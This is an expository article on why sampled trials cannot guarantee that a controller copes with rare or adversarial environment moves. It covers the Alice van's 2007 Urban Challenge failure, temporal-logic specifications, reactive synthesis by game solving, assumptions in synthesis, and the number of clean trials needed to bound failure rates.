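# Why sampled trials cannot guarantee a controller against rare or adversarial environment moves

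## Testing a controller against its environment

A controller is the program or device that chooses what a machine does next, such as how hard a car brakes or which way a robot turns. The result of each choice also depends on events outside its control, such as another driver pulling out, a sensor failing or a door closing. Engineers can find out whether a controller copes with such events in two broad ways. If they can write down everything the surroundings may do, they can compute a controller that succeeds in every case. They can also run a controller many times, in simulation or in the real world, and look at the results. Trials require much less advance knowledge, but they test the controller only against the events that happen to occur during them.

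### The failure of Alice

Alice was a driverless Ford van that a team of 50 students and researchers, most of them from Caltech, entered in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race for autonomous vehicles in traffic run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Before the qualifying event, the team had spent 15 months on programming, debugging and test driving, and Alice had driven more than 300 miles on its own. It failed to qualify. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013), in *Verifying Cyber-Physical Interactions in Safety-Critical Systems*, traced the failure to a defect that had not shown up in those miles or in hours of simulation. Wongpiromsarn (2010), in *Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems*, puts the simulation at thousands of hours.

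The defect appeared in a test of left turns into traffic. Ten to twelve human-driven cars circled the outer loop of a figure-eight road network. Alice started on the single-lane road in the middle and had to stop at a T-intersection, merge into the traffic that had right of way, and then keep circling one half of the figure eight for 30 minutes.

Several parts of the control software mattered here. A path planner drew the route through the turn, and a lower-level controller steered along it. A separate module for obstacle avoidance braked hard whenever the van came too close to an obstacle or strayed too far from its path. Finally, to protect the steering gear, the software limited how fast the wheels could turn from side to side at low speed. Each of these is a reasonable thing to build. At the intersection they combined as follows:

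1. The planner produced a path with a sharp left turn while the van was moving slowly.
2. The steering limit kept the wheels from turning quickly enough, and the van drifted off the path.
3. The obstacle-avoidance module reacted to the deviation by braking.
4. The planner drew a new path from where the van now was, with an even sharper turn, to try the merge again.
5. The van, now slower still, could follow the new path even less well, and the cycle began again.

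Alice, the team's van, stuttered in the middle of a busy intersection and nearly collided with another vehicle. According to Wongpiromsarn, the van had two attempts at this test and behaved unsafely in both. In the team's final report, *Sensing, Navigation and Reasoning Technologies for the DARPA Urban Challenge*, Burdick, duToit and colleagues count the other two qualifying tests as complete and blame the merging tests for the result.

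The defect caused failures in both attempts at this test, but it had been rare in the team's earlier driving, which evidently did not combine a tight turn, a low speed and a merge in the same way. Mileage alone is therefore a poor predictor of how a vehicle will perform once the mix of situations changes. The team also had little chance to rehearse, because the organisers handed over the list of checkpoints about five minutes before each run.

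### Environment moves, runs and policies

An environment move is anything that the controller does not choose and that affects what happens next. For Alice as a whole, the other cars' movements and any sensor faults were environment moves. What counts as an environment move depends on which part of the machine an engineer is studying. If the controller is only the low-level program that steers along a given path, then a new path from the planner and a braking command are also environment moves, because either can arrive at any moment and the steering program does not choose it.

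The Caltech team had tested each component separately, relying on what Mitra and colleagues call "reasonable-sounding but informal assumptions" about the other components and the physical surroundings. Mitra and colleagues instead propose open modelling, in which a component's designer must write down precisely everything its environment might do, including failures and noise, and then analyse the component against all of it. They applied this to a model of Alice's steering controller and vehicle, and found that the van stays close to its path if the braking commands do not come too often, the turns are not too sharp for the length of the path, and the controller updates often enough for the van's top speed. Nobody had imposed the second condition on the planner.

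A policy, usually called a strategy in games, is a rule that gives the controller's next action from what has happened so far. A run is one sequence of states, controller actions and environment moves, and a sampled run is one observed in simulation or in the world. If the policy is deterministic, the starting state and the environment's moves determine the whole run, so from a given starting state there are as many possible runs as there are sequences of environment moves. An environment with only two possible moves at each step can produce 2³⁰ sequences in 30 steps, more than a billion.

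### Specifications

To say whether a run was a success, engineers need a specification, which is a formal statement of which runs are acceptable. A common language for this is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced for the purpose in 1977. It takes plain statements about a single state, such as "the light is green", and adds operators that place them in time. If p is such a statement, then

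- □p, "always p", holds on a run if p is true in every state of the run;
- ◇p, "eventually p", holds on a run if p is true in at least one state of it.

Safety is the requirement that something bad never happens, and its simplest form is □p. Reachability is the requirement that something good eventually happens, written ◇p. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, write the rules of the Urban Challenge this way. "No collision" becomes □(the area under the vehicle contains no obstacle), and visiting a checkpoint becomes ◇(the vehicle is at the checkpoint). The combined formula □(p → ◇q) requires q to follow eventually every time p happens, which suits rules such as "whenever the parking signal comes, go to the parking area".

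The specification determines what counts as a failure. Alice nearly collided but never did, so both of its bad runs would pass a specification that required only "no collision". Requiring the van to always stay within a fixed distance of its planned path could have caught the problem earlier in the cycle, if the distance were small enough.

Wongpiromsarn defines a system as correct with respect to a specification φ if all of its possible runs satisfy φ. Testing is difficult mostly because this definition covers every possible run. One run that violates φ proves the system incorrect, but a run that satisfies φ doesn't prove that the others do. Mitra and colleagues point out that a finite number of simulations, without further analysis, cannot rule out a safety violation, even in a finite-state model that runs for a long time.

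### Two models of the environment

The first way to model an environment is to list the moves it may make in each state, without assigning them probabilities. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues do this for an autonomous car turning left across the path of an oncoming car. They divide the intersection into numbered cells. At each time step, the oncoming car either stays in its cell or moves to the next. The autonomous car must eventually reach cell 9, and the two cars must never be in cell 4, where their paths cross, at the same time.

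No controller can guarantee success against this environment, because "stay" is an allowed move at every step, so the oncoming car may drive into cell 4 and stay there forever. The example therefore includes the added assumption that the oncoming car eventually drives past the crossing point. Under that assumption, the autonomous car can wait until the crossing is clear and then turn. Finding such a controller means solving a game between the controller and its environment.

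The second kind of model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, and the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. For each state and action, these probabilities add up to 1, and they stay the same however often the controller returns to that state. Once the designer has fixed a policy, chance alone determines what happens, so an outcome such as "the cars ever collide" has a definite probability.

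The same intersection can be modeled as an MDP in which the oncoming car stays in its cell with probability 0.9 at each step. The probability that it remains in cell 4 for 50 further steps is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and the probability that it remains there forever is zero. A controller that waits will therefore get through with probability 1. This result no longer needs the extra assumption about the oncoming car, but it does assume that a fixed probability describes the other driver's behavior.

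This can be a large assumption when the environment contains people. In another example, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a surveillance drone whose human operator sometimes picks the next road for it to follow. The model assumes the operator chooses among three roads with fixed probabilities and, for simplicity, that high and low workload are equally likely. That may be adequate for estimating how long an average mission takes, but it would poorly describe an operator who changes habits during the mission. It would be even less accurate for someone on the ground who watches the drone and reacts to it.

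The support of a probability distribution over environment moves is the set of moves with probability above zero. In the door game, for example, a robot can reach its goal in two steps through a corridor, where the environment may shut a door and trap it for good, or in three steps by a loop that has no door. The support in the corridor is {door stays open, door shuts} whether the door shuts on half of all crossings or on one in a million. It changes only if the probability that the door shuts is exactly zero or exactly one.

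An analysis that lists allowed moves considers only whether a move has nonzero probability, so it treats a door that shuts often the same as one that shuts with probability one in a million. The results of trials depend on how large that probability is. A hundred crossings would almost certainly reveal that the first door can shut, but the second would almost certainly stay open every time, just like a door that never shuts.

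### What the designer can find out

How much a designer can establish depends on the available access to the environment. The usual kinds, from weakest to strongest, are these:

1. Runs with reset. The designer can start the system in its initial state, let a policy act, watch the run and start again. A state that the policy seldom reaches will seldom come up for testing.
2. Sampling from any chosen state. The designer can put the system into any state, try an action and observe one outcome. A simulator may allow this, so that the robot can face the door a thousand times without first having to travel to it.
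3. The graph of possible transitions, in addition to sampling. The designer knows which outcomes each action can have, without knowing how likely they are. For the door game this means knowing that the door can shut even if it never has.
4. The full model. The designer knows every probability as well, and can calculate how often a policy fails without running it at all.

The first two are forms of sampling access, in which the designer can try actions and observe outcomes but never sees the underlying probabilities. For rare events, the important step is from the second kind to the third. Observing a transition shows that it is possible, but no amount of sampling can by itself show that a transition not yet seen is impossible.

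Alice's test drives were runs with reset. A simulation can come closer to the second kind of access, but only for the environment moves its programmers included. Mitra and colleagues add that the standard engineering tools of the time, such as Simulink, ran deterministic models and could not represent an environment with several possible moves. These tools also recorded the state only at separate points in time, so what happened in between needed further analysis.

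### What a guarantee can promise

A worst-case guarantee holds for every environment move that the model allows. In the door game, a robot that takes the loop reaches its goal in three steps, whatever the door does. This remains true under any probabilities we assign to the door's moves.

A bound on the failure probability limits how often runs fail but does not rule failure out. If the door shuts on at most one crossing in 200, a robot that takes the corridor is trapped with probability at most 0.005. The bound depends on that rate, so it no longer applies if the door begins to shut more often or if somebody shuts it whenever the robot approaches.

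The third kind is common in learning theory. Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, the result is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. For the robot, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this means that with probability at least 0.95, the learning method returns a policy whose chance of reaching the goal is within 0.01 of the best that any policy achieves. Here δ limits the risk that unrepresentative sampled runs mislead the method altogether, and ε is the shortfall allowed even when the samples are good.

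That shortfall can be large enough to cover the risk of the door shutting. The loop always succeeds, so the best possible chance of reaching the goal is 1. If the door shuts on one crossing in 200, the corridor succeeds with probability 0.995, which is within 0.01 of the best. A method that returns the corridor therefore satisfies its PAC guarantee, even though its robot can still end up behind a shut door. To rule this out, a designer needs either a smaller ε, which generally takes more samples, or a worst-case guarantee.

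Worst-case guarantees are also limited because, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note, a proof concerns the model and not the actual system. If the real loop also has a door that the designer left out of the model, the robot can get stuck there despite the proof.

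## How solving a game accounts for every environment move

Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller that meets its specification whatever its environment does. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to the logician Alonzo Church, who posed it in 1957. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber published a solution in 1969. After Pnueli proposed LTL as a specification language, the problem became turning an LTL formula into a working program, and in 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved how much computation this takes in the worst case.

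### One strategy for all environment behavior

In each step the environment chooses an input, and the controller sees it and chooses an output. This goes on forever. A controller strategy σ fixes the next output for every possible history, and an environment strategy τ does the same for the inputs, so σ and τ together produce exactly one infinite run. The synthesis problem for a specification φ is to find a σ such that

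for every τ, the run of σ and τ satisfies φ,

or to establish that no such σ exists. A σ with this property is a winning strategy, and a specification that has one is realizable.

In a small realizable example from *SemML* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2025), the controller must grant a request in the step after it arrives and grant nothing otherwise. The controller needs only one bit of memory, to record whether a request arrived in the last step.

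Suppose instead that the controller must issue a grant exactly one step before each request. For any fixed list of requests, a suitable list of grants exists, but no single strategy can produce the right grants for every list, because a strategy depends only on the past. The environment can send a request after every step without a grant and send none after every step with one. A winning strategy must be a single σ that works against all τ, which is a stronger condition than there being a good response to each τ.

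A solver translates the problem into a reactive game on a finite graph and works through its states. It cannot try each environment strategy in turn because there are infinitely many.

### The door game in full

The door game has six states and eight moves:

| State | Who moves | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| start | controller | to corridor, or to loop 1 |
| corridor | environment | open: to goal; shut: to trap |
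| loop 1 | controller | to loop 2 |
| loop 2 | controller | to goal |
| goal | controller | stay |
| trap | controller | stay |

The specification is ◇goal. The robot wins if it eventually reaches the goal, by either route.

### Working backwards from the goal

The main tool for solving such a game is the controllable predecessor. For a set of states W, the controllable predecessor CPre(W) contains the states from which the controller can make sure that the next state is in W. A state belongs to CPre(W) if

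- the controller moves there and at least one of its moves leads into W, or
- the environment moves there and all of its moves lead into W.

To solve a reachability game, the solver starts with W₀, the set of target states, and repeatedly computes Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∪ CPre(Wᵢ). It stops when a round adds nothing new. In the door game this takes four rounds:

| Round | State added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | goal | it is the target |
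| 1 | loop 2 | its move leads to goal |
| 2 | loop 1 | its move leads to loop 2 |
| 3 | start | the controller can choose loop 1 |
| 4 | none | the set is complete |

The corridor never enters the set. Its move "open" leads to the goal, but "shut" leads to the trap, whose only move leads back to itself. One environment move that leads outside the set is enough to keep the corridor out.

The table also contains the winning strategy. In each state the controller picks a move to a state added in an earlier round, so from the start it picks loop 1. The round number falls with every step, so the robot reaches the goal in at most three steps.

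The calculation depends on who controls the door but not on how often it shuts. If the robot could operate the door remotely, the corridor would be a controller state. The corridor would then enter the set in round 1, and the start would enter in round 2 through the two-step route.

In a safety game, the solver works in the opposite direction, beginning with all safe states and removing those from which the controller cannot stay inside the remaining set. For the specification "never in the trap", it begins with every state except the trap and removes the corridor in the first round. It removes no other states, because the robot can still take the loop from the start state.

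### States instead of runs

If an environment can choose from three moves on each of 20 turns, it can produce 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 different sequences of moves, and testing a single strategy against all of them would take that many runs. A solver works on the game graph instead, and a graph with 100 states and three moves per state has only 300 edges. Every round except the last adds at least one state to the winning set, so there are at most 100 rounds, and a solver that checks every edge in every round makes at most 30,000 checks. A more efficient solver handles each edge only once by recording, for each environment state, how many of its moves do not yet lead into the winning set.

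The saving is valid because whether the controller can force a win from a state does not depend on how the run got there. If it can force a win from loop 1, it can do so after any history that ends there. Checking an environment move once in a given state therefore covers every run in which the environment makes that move from that state, however rare those runs are.

Křetínský and colleagues use the same asymmetry between the players in their solver, SemML, which builds the graph piece by piece. At a controller state, SemML needs only one promising move to continue, but at an environment state it has to explore every move. A machine-learning component ranks the controller's moves. A bad ranking can slow the solver but cannot produce a wrong answer, because SemML still solves the part of the game it has built and counts unexplored states as lost.

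Solving the game works only if each state records everything about the past that matters for the specification. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) describes an underwater vehicle that must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, while avoiding coral reefs. The vehicle's position does not show which it has already visited, so the solver has to add this record to the state. There are four possibilities (neither, one, the other, or both), so a graph of 100 states grows to 400. More complicated specifications need much longer records, which is the main reason synthesis takes so much computation.

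### Why the controller loses

Suppose a wall blocks the entrance to the loop, so the corridor is the only way out of the start. The winning set is then {goal, loop 2, loop 1}, which excludes the start. To show why, the solver can output an environment strategy in which the environment waits until the robot is in the corridor and then shuts the door.

If the controller loses a reachability game, the environment has a strategy that keeps it from ever reaching the target. At a state outside the final winning set, all moves stay outside the set if it is the controller's turn, and at least one does if it is the environment's turn. Otherwise the solver would have added the state to the set. The environment can therefore keep the run outside the set forever by always choosing a move that stays outside.

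An environment strategy shows a designer what has to change. In the left-turn example, the strategy is to park the oncoming car in the shared cell. The designer can give the controller another route, weaken the specification, or, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues did, add an assumption that rules out this strategy.

The explanation can also be checked independently. *Natural Synthesis* (Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to solve synthesis problems by writing hardware circuits. When a language model classifies a specification as unrealizable, it must supply a circuit that acts as the environment. A model checker, a program that examines all executions of a design, then tests whether this circuit defeats every controller.

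When the solver works on a simplified graph, the environment strategy it finds may be an artefact of the simplification. Suppose a designer merges the corridor and loop 1 into a single environment state, "first leg". From there the environment can move to the trap, so the controller loses the simplified game. But the environment's strategy amounts to shutting a door on the robot in loop 1, which has no door. *Full LTL Synthesis over Infinite-State Arenas* (2025) presents a method for infinite-state systems that checks whether each environment strategy found in a finite simplification is spurious.

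### Requirements that recur forever

A vacuum-cleaning robot should visit every room again and again. In LTL, □◇G ("always eventually G") holds on a run if G is true infinitely often. To solve a game with one such requirement, the solver

1. computes the states from which the controller can force a visit to G;
2. discards every G-state from which the controller cannot force its way back into that set;
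3. repeats the calculation with the smaller G until no more states drop out.

From the states that remain, the controller can force a visit to G, then another, and so on without end.

The robot can only do this if the doors cooperate. Specifications of the type known as generalized reactivity (1), or GR(1), combine recurring assumptions about the environment with recurring guarantees by the controller:

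(□◇A₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Aₘ) → (□◇G₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Gₙ).

*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) uses the robot as its example. Aᵢ holds when door i is open, and Gᵢ holds when the robot is in room i. If every door opens infinitely often, the robot must visit every room infinitely often. A typical winning strategy visits the rooms in rotation. At each point, the controller either moves the robot closer to the next room or keeps the run in a region where some assumption stays unmet for as long as the run remains there.

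Krishna and colleagues also describe how the environment can defeat the robot by opening each door while the robot is far away and closing it as soon as the robot tries to pass. Every door opens infinitely often, so all the assumptions hold, yet the robot never gets through.

A second game shows how much the choice of strategy can matter. In each round the controller shows heads or tails on a coin. The environment sees it, then shows a side of its own coin or sits the round out. The controller must make the coins match on heads infinitely often and on tails infinitely often, assuming that the environment shows each side infinitely often. It wins by showing heads until the environment shows heads, then tails until the environment shows tails, and so on. To stop the controller from winning, the environment would eventually have to stop showing one of the sides, which breaks the assumption.

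A controller that switches sides on a timer loses this game. The environment can always show the opposite side, so it shows both sides infinitely often and the controller never matches it. Trials could easily miss the difference between the two controllers, because both would match in about half of all rounds against an environment that tosses a fair coin.

### The cost of synthesis

Pnueli and Rosner proved that synthesis for full LTL is 2-EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm can always solve it in doubly exponential time, and no algorithm can do fundamentally better on every input. It takes this long mostly because the solver has to add a record of the past to each state. A deterministic automaton built from the LTL formula keeps this record, and it can need a number of states that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. If a formula of length n needed exactly 2 to the power 2ⁿ states,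 n = 5 would give about 4.3 billion states and n = 6 about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

GR(1) avoids one of the two exponentials. For a fixed number of assumptions and guarantees, the time to solve a GR(1) game grows only polynomially with the size of the game graph. The graph can still grow exponentially with the number of input and output variables, since n on/off variables have 2ⁿ combinations.

Practical problems are often far easier than the worst case. SYNTCOMP, an annual competition for synthesis tools, collects benchmark specifications from research projects and the literature. Jacobs and colleagues report that the 2021 edition had 942 LTL benchmarks, with a median of 4 inputs and 3 outputs and a maximum of 70 inputs and 64 outputs. The median formula was 896 characters long, and the longest was 330,512. The winning tool solved 90% of the benchmarks.

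With 70 on/off inputs, the environment has 2⁷⁰ possible moves in each step, or about 10²¹, which is too many for a solver to check one at a time. Many tools instead use binary decision diagrams, which can represent a huge set of moves compactly and let the solver process the whole set in one operation, without leaving any move out. In the 2020 contest for games that were already in graph form, switching to this representation alone made one solver almost ten times faster.

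The 2025 competition had 1,586 LTL specifications and allowed each tool 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory per specification. According to Schmitt and colleagues, the winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 and SemML solved 1,295. Many benchmarks come in families with an adjustable size, such as the number of clients a circuit serves. Křetínský and colleagues note that increasing that size by one often more than doubles the number of states, so most instances are either trivial or hopeless. They tested SemML and the earlier champion, Strix, on the 2024 benchmarks with a 30-minute limit per instance. Both tools solved 815 instances in under ten seconds, and neither solved another 84 within the limit.

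Schmitt and colleagues did better on the 2025 benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The language model wrote a circuit, and a model checker either proved it correct or returned a run that violated the specification. The language model then used any such run to repair the circuit. It solved 1,392 specifications without feedback and 1,467 after two rounds of repair. The circuits it writes are not guaranteed to be correct, but the check covers all executions, so the accepted circuits are as reliable as those of a conventional solver.

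This does not extend to circuits that must work for any number of clients, because no algorithm can check such circuits in general. Schmitt and colleagues verified their designs separately for each number of clients up to the largest in the competition, so the designs remain unproved for larger numbers.

### Moves missing from the model

A winning strategy covers every environment move in the game graph, but not moves the designer left out. If the designer of the door game forgets that the door can shut, the only environment move at the corridor is "open". The corridor then enters the winning set in round 1, together with loop 2, and the start enters in round 2. The solver finds a two-step route to the goal and correctly proves that it always works in this graph, but the door may still shut and block the robot when it runs.

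Omissions can be harder to spot when the model simplifies physical movement. Watanabe and colleagues represent an underwater vehicle and a school of fish as two players who take turns moving between the cells of a grid. The fish's strategy is unknown, so the vehicle's strategy has to succeed against any strategy the fish might use. As they point out, the turn-taking exists only in the abstraction, and real fish can move at any time. If the model allows the fish one cell per turn, it leaves out a fish that crosses two cells while the vehicle crosses one. The guarantee holds at sea only if every real movement matches some sequence of moves that the model allows.

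### Assumptions that fail

Designers often add an assumption to exclude an environment move. Most synthesis methods then look for a strategy that satisfies "assumptions → guarantees". This implication is false only when the assumptions hold and the guarantees do not, so once an assumption fails, the controller meets its specification whatever it does.

In the door game, suppose the designer assumes that the door never shuts on the robot. The specification becomes □¬trap → ◇goal, which is equivalent to ◇(trap ∨ goal), so the trap becomes a target state along with the goal. The corridor enters the winning set in round 1, because both of its moves lead to a target, and the start follows in round 2. A robot behind a shut door now counts as a success. The controller can take the corridor, just as it could if the designer had deleted the "shut" move, although the assumption leaves a written record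 of what the designer relied on.

In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player. Krishna and colleagues describe the same kind of "cheating" in the vacuum robot, which can stand next to a door forever to keep it from opening. The assumption then fails, and the robot wins without cleaning another room.

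The controller may also stop meeting its requirements after a violation that it did nothing to cause. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system designed on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If too many arrive, the specification permits the system to stop serving all of them. Responding a little more slowly, or ignoring only the 101st plane, would be better.

### Controllers that degrade gracefully

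The simplest remedy is to rank the outcomes. Bloem and colleagues describe a scale on which the controller scores 2 if it fulfils the guarantees, 1 if both the assumptions and the guarantees fail, and 0 if only the guarantees fail. In the door game, the assumption is that the door never shuts on the robot. The loop always scores 2, while the corridor scores 2 if the door stays open and 1 if it shuts. A solver that maximizes the worst-case score picks the loop, so the robot no longer depends on the assumption.

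Often no strategy can fulfil the guarantees without the assumptions, so the aim is to limit the damage. Bloem and colleagues review one approach, k-resilience, in which a controller keeps its guarantees as long as no more than k violations of the safety assumptions occur between quiet periods long enough for it to recover. This suits an environment that occasionally violates the assumptions, such as a sensor that drops a few readings. It could not help a robot that has entered the corridor, because one violation puts the robot in a trap with no exit.

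Other methods minimize violations of the guarantees relative to violations of the assumptions, for instance by counting the time steps in which each occurs. Bloem and colleagues point out that existing methods of this kind still optimize for the worst environment. The resulting controller may do no better than necessary when the environment is more cooperative.

Preventing the controller from forcing the environment to break its assumptions is a separate problem. Standard GR(1) solvers partly solve it by requiring the controller to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. A controller that must grant each request in the next step therefore cannot refuse all grants to force a violation. If the guarantee is only that a grant must come eventually, the controller can still refuse, because it never breaks the guarantee at any particular moment.

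Krishna and colleagues seek a strategy that always leaves the environment able to meet its assumptions and also fulfils as many guarantees as possible when some assumptions fail. Directly combining the existing methods for these two aims takes time doubly exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees.

Their alternative does part of the work while the robot is running. Before the robot is switched on, a solver computes a separate strategy for each set of doors that might keep opening, which makes eight strategies for three doors. During operation, a monitor for each door estimates how likely the door is to keep opening. At each step the robot picks a strategy at random, with probabilities based on these estimates. Krishna and colleagues prove that the robot almost surely converges on the strategy for the doors that do keep opening. In theory this can take exponentially many steps,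 but in all their benchmarks it took no more than a few hundred.

The proof needs two conditions. First, as long as the robot leaves every door free to open, its actions must not affect which doors keep opening. Second, each door that keeps opening must reopen within some fixed time limit, which the robot does not need to know. A door that shuts whenever the robot approaches may violate these conditions, so the method gives up the guarantee against such a door in return for better behavior with ordinary ones. The value of that trade depends on whether anyone is operating the doors against the robot.

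### Assumptions in published guarantees

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed the assumptions researchers make about cyber-physical systems, such as cars and drones, in which software controls physical processes. They collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. In their framework, a guarantee proved for a model carries over to the actual system if these assumptions are true.

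Li and colleagues labeled each assumption with one or more subjects. Modeling assumptions, such as whether a set of equations describes the vehicle accurately enough, accounted for 53.8% of the labels. The environment and other agents accounted for 7.1%, and faults and human behavior for less than 6% each. These shares partly reflect the choice of papers, since the survey left out research on security and human-machine interaction.

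Safety was the most common type of guarantee, at 27%. Assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the conditions behind safety guarantees than of those behind guarantees of feasibility or performance. Li and colleagues conclude that authors often leave the link between perception and safety unstated. Similarly, a game may include every movement a pedestrian can make and still assume that the car always knows where the pedestrian is. The camera missing the pedestrian is another environment move, and the guarantee covers it only if the designer adds it to the graph.

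One paper in the survey does state its sensing assumption. Its safety proof requires that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. A designer can build this limit into a game by letting the environment drop measurements up to that limit. Engineers can also compare the limit with the number of measurements the real sensor loses.

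## What sampled trials show about rare environment moves

An engineer who cannot list everything the environment may do can still run the controller many times and count the failures. The fraction of runs that fail estimates the failure rate. Even if none fail, the result limits how high that rate can plausibly be.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the robot in the door game always takes the corridor, and the door shuts with the same probability q on every crossing, regardless of what happened on earlier ones. The door stays open on a single crossing with probability 1 − q, so it stays open on all N crossings with probability (1 − q)ᴺ.

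With q = 0.0001, the door traps no robot in about 90% of 1,000-trip tests, yet it may be a serious hazard in daily use. If 100 robots each make one trip a day, they make 36,500 trips in a year, and the probability that the door traps at least one robot is 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰⁰, or about 97%.

To plan a better test, the engineer first picks the highest acceptable failure rate, q₀. A common standard is 95% confidence, which means that a controller with failure rate q₀ would pass the test at most 5% of the time. A worse controller would pass even less often. The number of clean trips N must therefore satisfy

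(1 − q₀)ᴺ ≤ 0.05, or N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q₀).

For q₀ = 0.0001 this gives 29,956 trips. When the rate is small, N ≈ 3/q₀ is a good approximation.

| Failure rate | Chance that 1,000 trials are all clean | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | about 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | about 300 million |

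The last row would apply to a corridor with two doors that each shut independently on one crossing in 10,000 and trap the robot only if both shut on the same crossing.

By the same formula, after 1,000 trips without a failure, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence only that the door shuts on at most about 0.3% of crossings. A test that allows for one failure must be longer, and needs about 47,400 trips to support the claim that q is at most 0.0001.

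The 95% is the probability that the test catches a bad door, not the probability that a door which passed is good, which also depends on how common bad doors are. Suppose 99 out of 100 doors from a supplier shut on one crossing in 10,000, and the rest never shut. If an engineer gives 10,000 of these doors the 29,956-trip test, about 495 of the 9,900 bad ones pass by luck, along with the 100 good ones, so more than 80% of the doors that pass are bad.

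All of this assumes that each trial ends with a clear result. A trial may not do so when a requirement such as "eventually reach the goal" has no deadline, because a robot that has not arrived when the trial stops might still arrive later.

### What must stay the same

The bound depends on three conditions:

- **The trials are independent.** If the door sticks only in hot weather, 1,000 trips on one cool morning amount to little more than a single trial of the weather.
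- **The environment behaves in use as it did in the trials.** A door in an empty test building may shut once in 10,000 crossings and much more often once people work there. Alice's test drives did not meet this condition, because the qualifying event involved a different mix of situations.
- **The system is unchanged.** The trials measure the failure rate of the policy that ran in them.

Software updates often break the last condition. Suppose the door closes on a timer, and an update makes the robot drive more slowly to save its battery. The robot then spends longer in the doorway, so the door may trap it on one crossing in 100. The engineer cannot learn this from the old version's 29,956 clean trips. To make the same claim from trials alone, the engineer has to repeat the whole test after each update.

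Some of the old evidence may still apply to the new policy. If the robot recorded when the door moved on each trip, the engineer can replay those movements in a simulator with the new policy. This works if the door would have moved the same way whatever the robot did, which isn't true of a door with a motion sensor or one that a person shuts on seeing the robot. The engineer can also argue that an update affects only, say, the robot's display and cannot change how it drives. That argument depends on knowledge of the software, and more clean trips would not strengthen it.

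### Software that must almost never fail

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software of the kind that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. Requirements for such systems typically allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ in ten hours runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

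Faster testing helps mainly with slow systems. A flight control program handles about ten inputs per second, or 360,000 in ten hours, so its failure probability per input must be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If a program handled one input a month and a tester could check each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same level of reliability would take 16 days. At one input per hour, it would take almost 32 years. Butler and Finelli add that a tester must determine whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

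Computers are much more powerful than they were in 1993, and a million simulated copies running in parallel at normal speed would complete 10¹⁰ hours in a little over a year. But the result would depend on whether the simulator produces rare inputs as often as the real world does, and nobody can check that by observing an aircraft for a feasible number of hours.

Fixing bugs does not avoid the problem either. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which testers removed bugs from a program one at a time. The failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a curve to this trend and calculated that the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 repairs, but by then the remaining bugs would appear so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. They generously assumed that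 the trend would continue far beyond the six repairs in the data.

Another idea is to combine several less reliable programs. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system acts on the majority answer. If each version is wrong on one execution in a million and the errors are independent, two or more versions are wrong on the same execution about three times in a trillion. At one execution per second, this gives a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. The engineer needs to test each version only enough to establish the one-in-a-million rate.

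Nearly all the improvement comes from assuming independence. Without that assumption, the failure rate in this example could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100 per hour. Testing the assumption directly requires enough trials to observe the versions failing together. Butler and Finelli describe a case in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Joint failures are then hundreds of times more frequent than independence predicts, but a 100-year test would most likely contain none.

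Failures are not always independent in practice. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would. In the corridor with two doors, an engineer could test each door about 30,000 times and multiply the rates at which they shut to estimate how often the robot gets trapped. But if a power cut shuts both doors on one crossing in 100,000, the robot gets trapped about 1,000 times as often as estimated. A set of 30,000 trips would contain no such power cut about 74% of the time.

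### How far a driverless car must drive

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. The report calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

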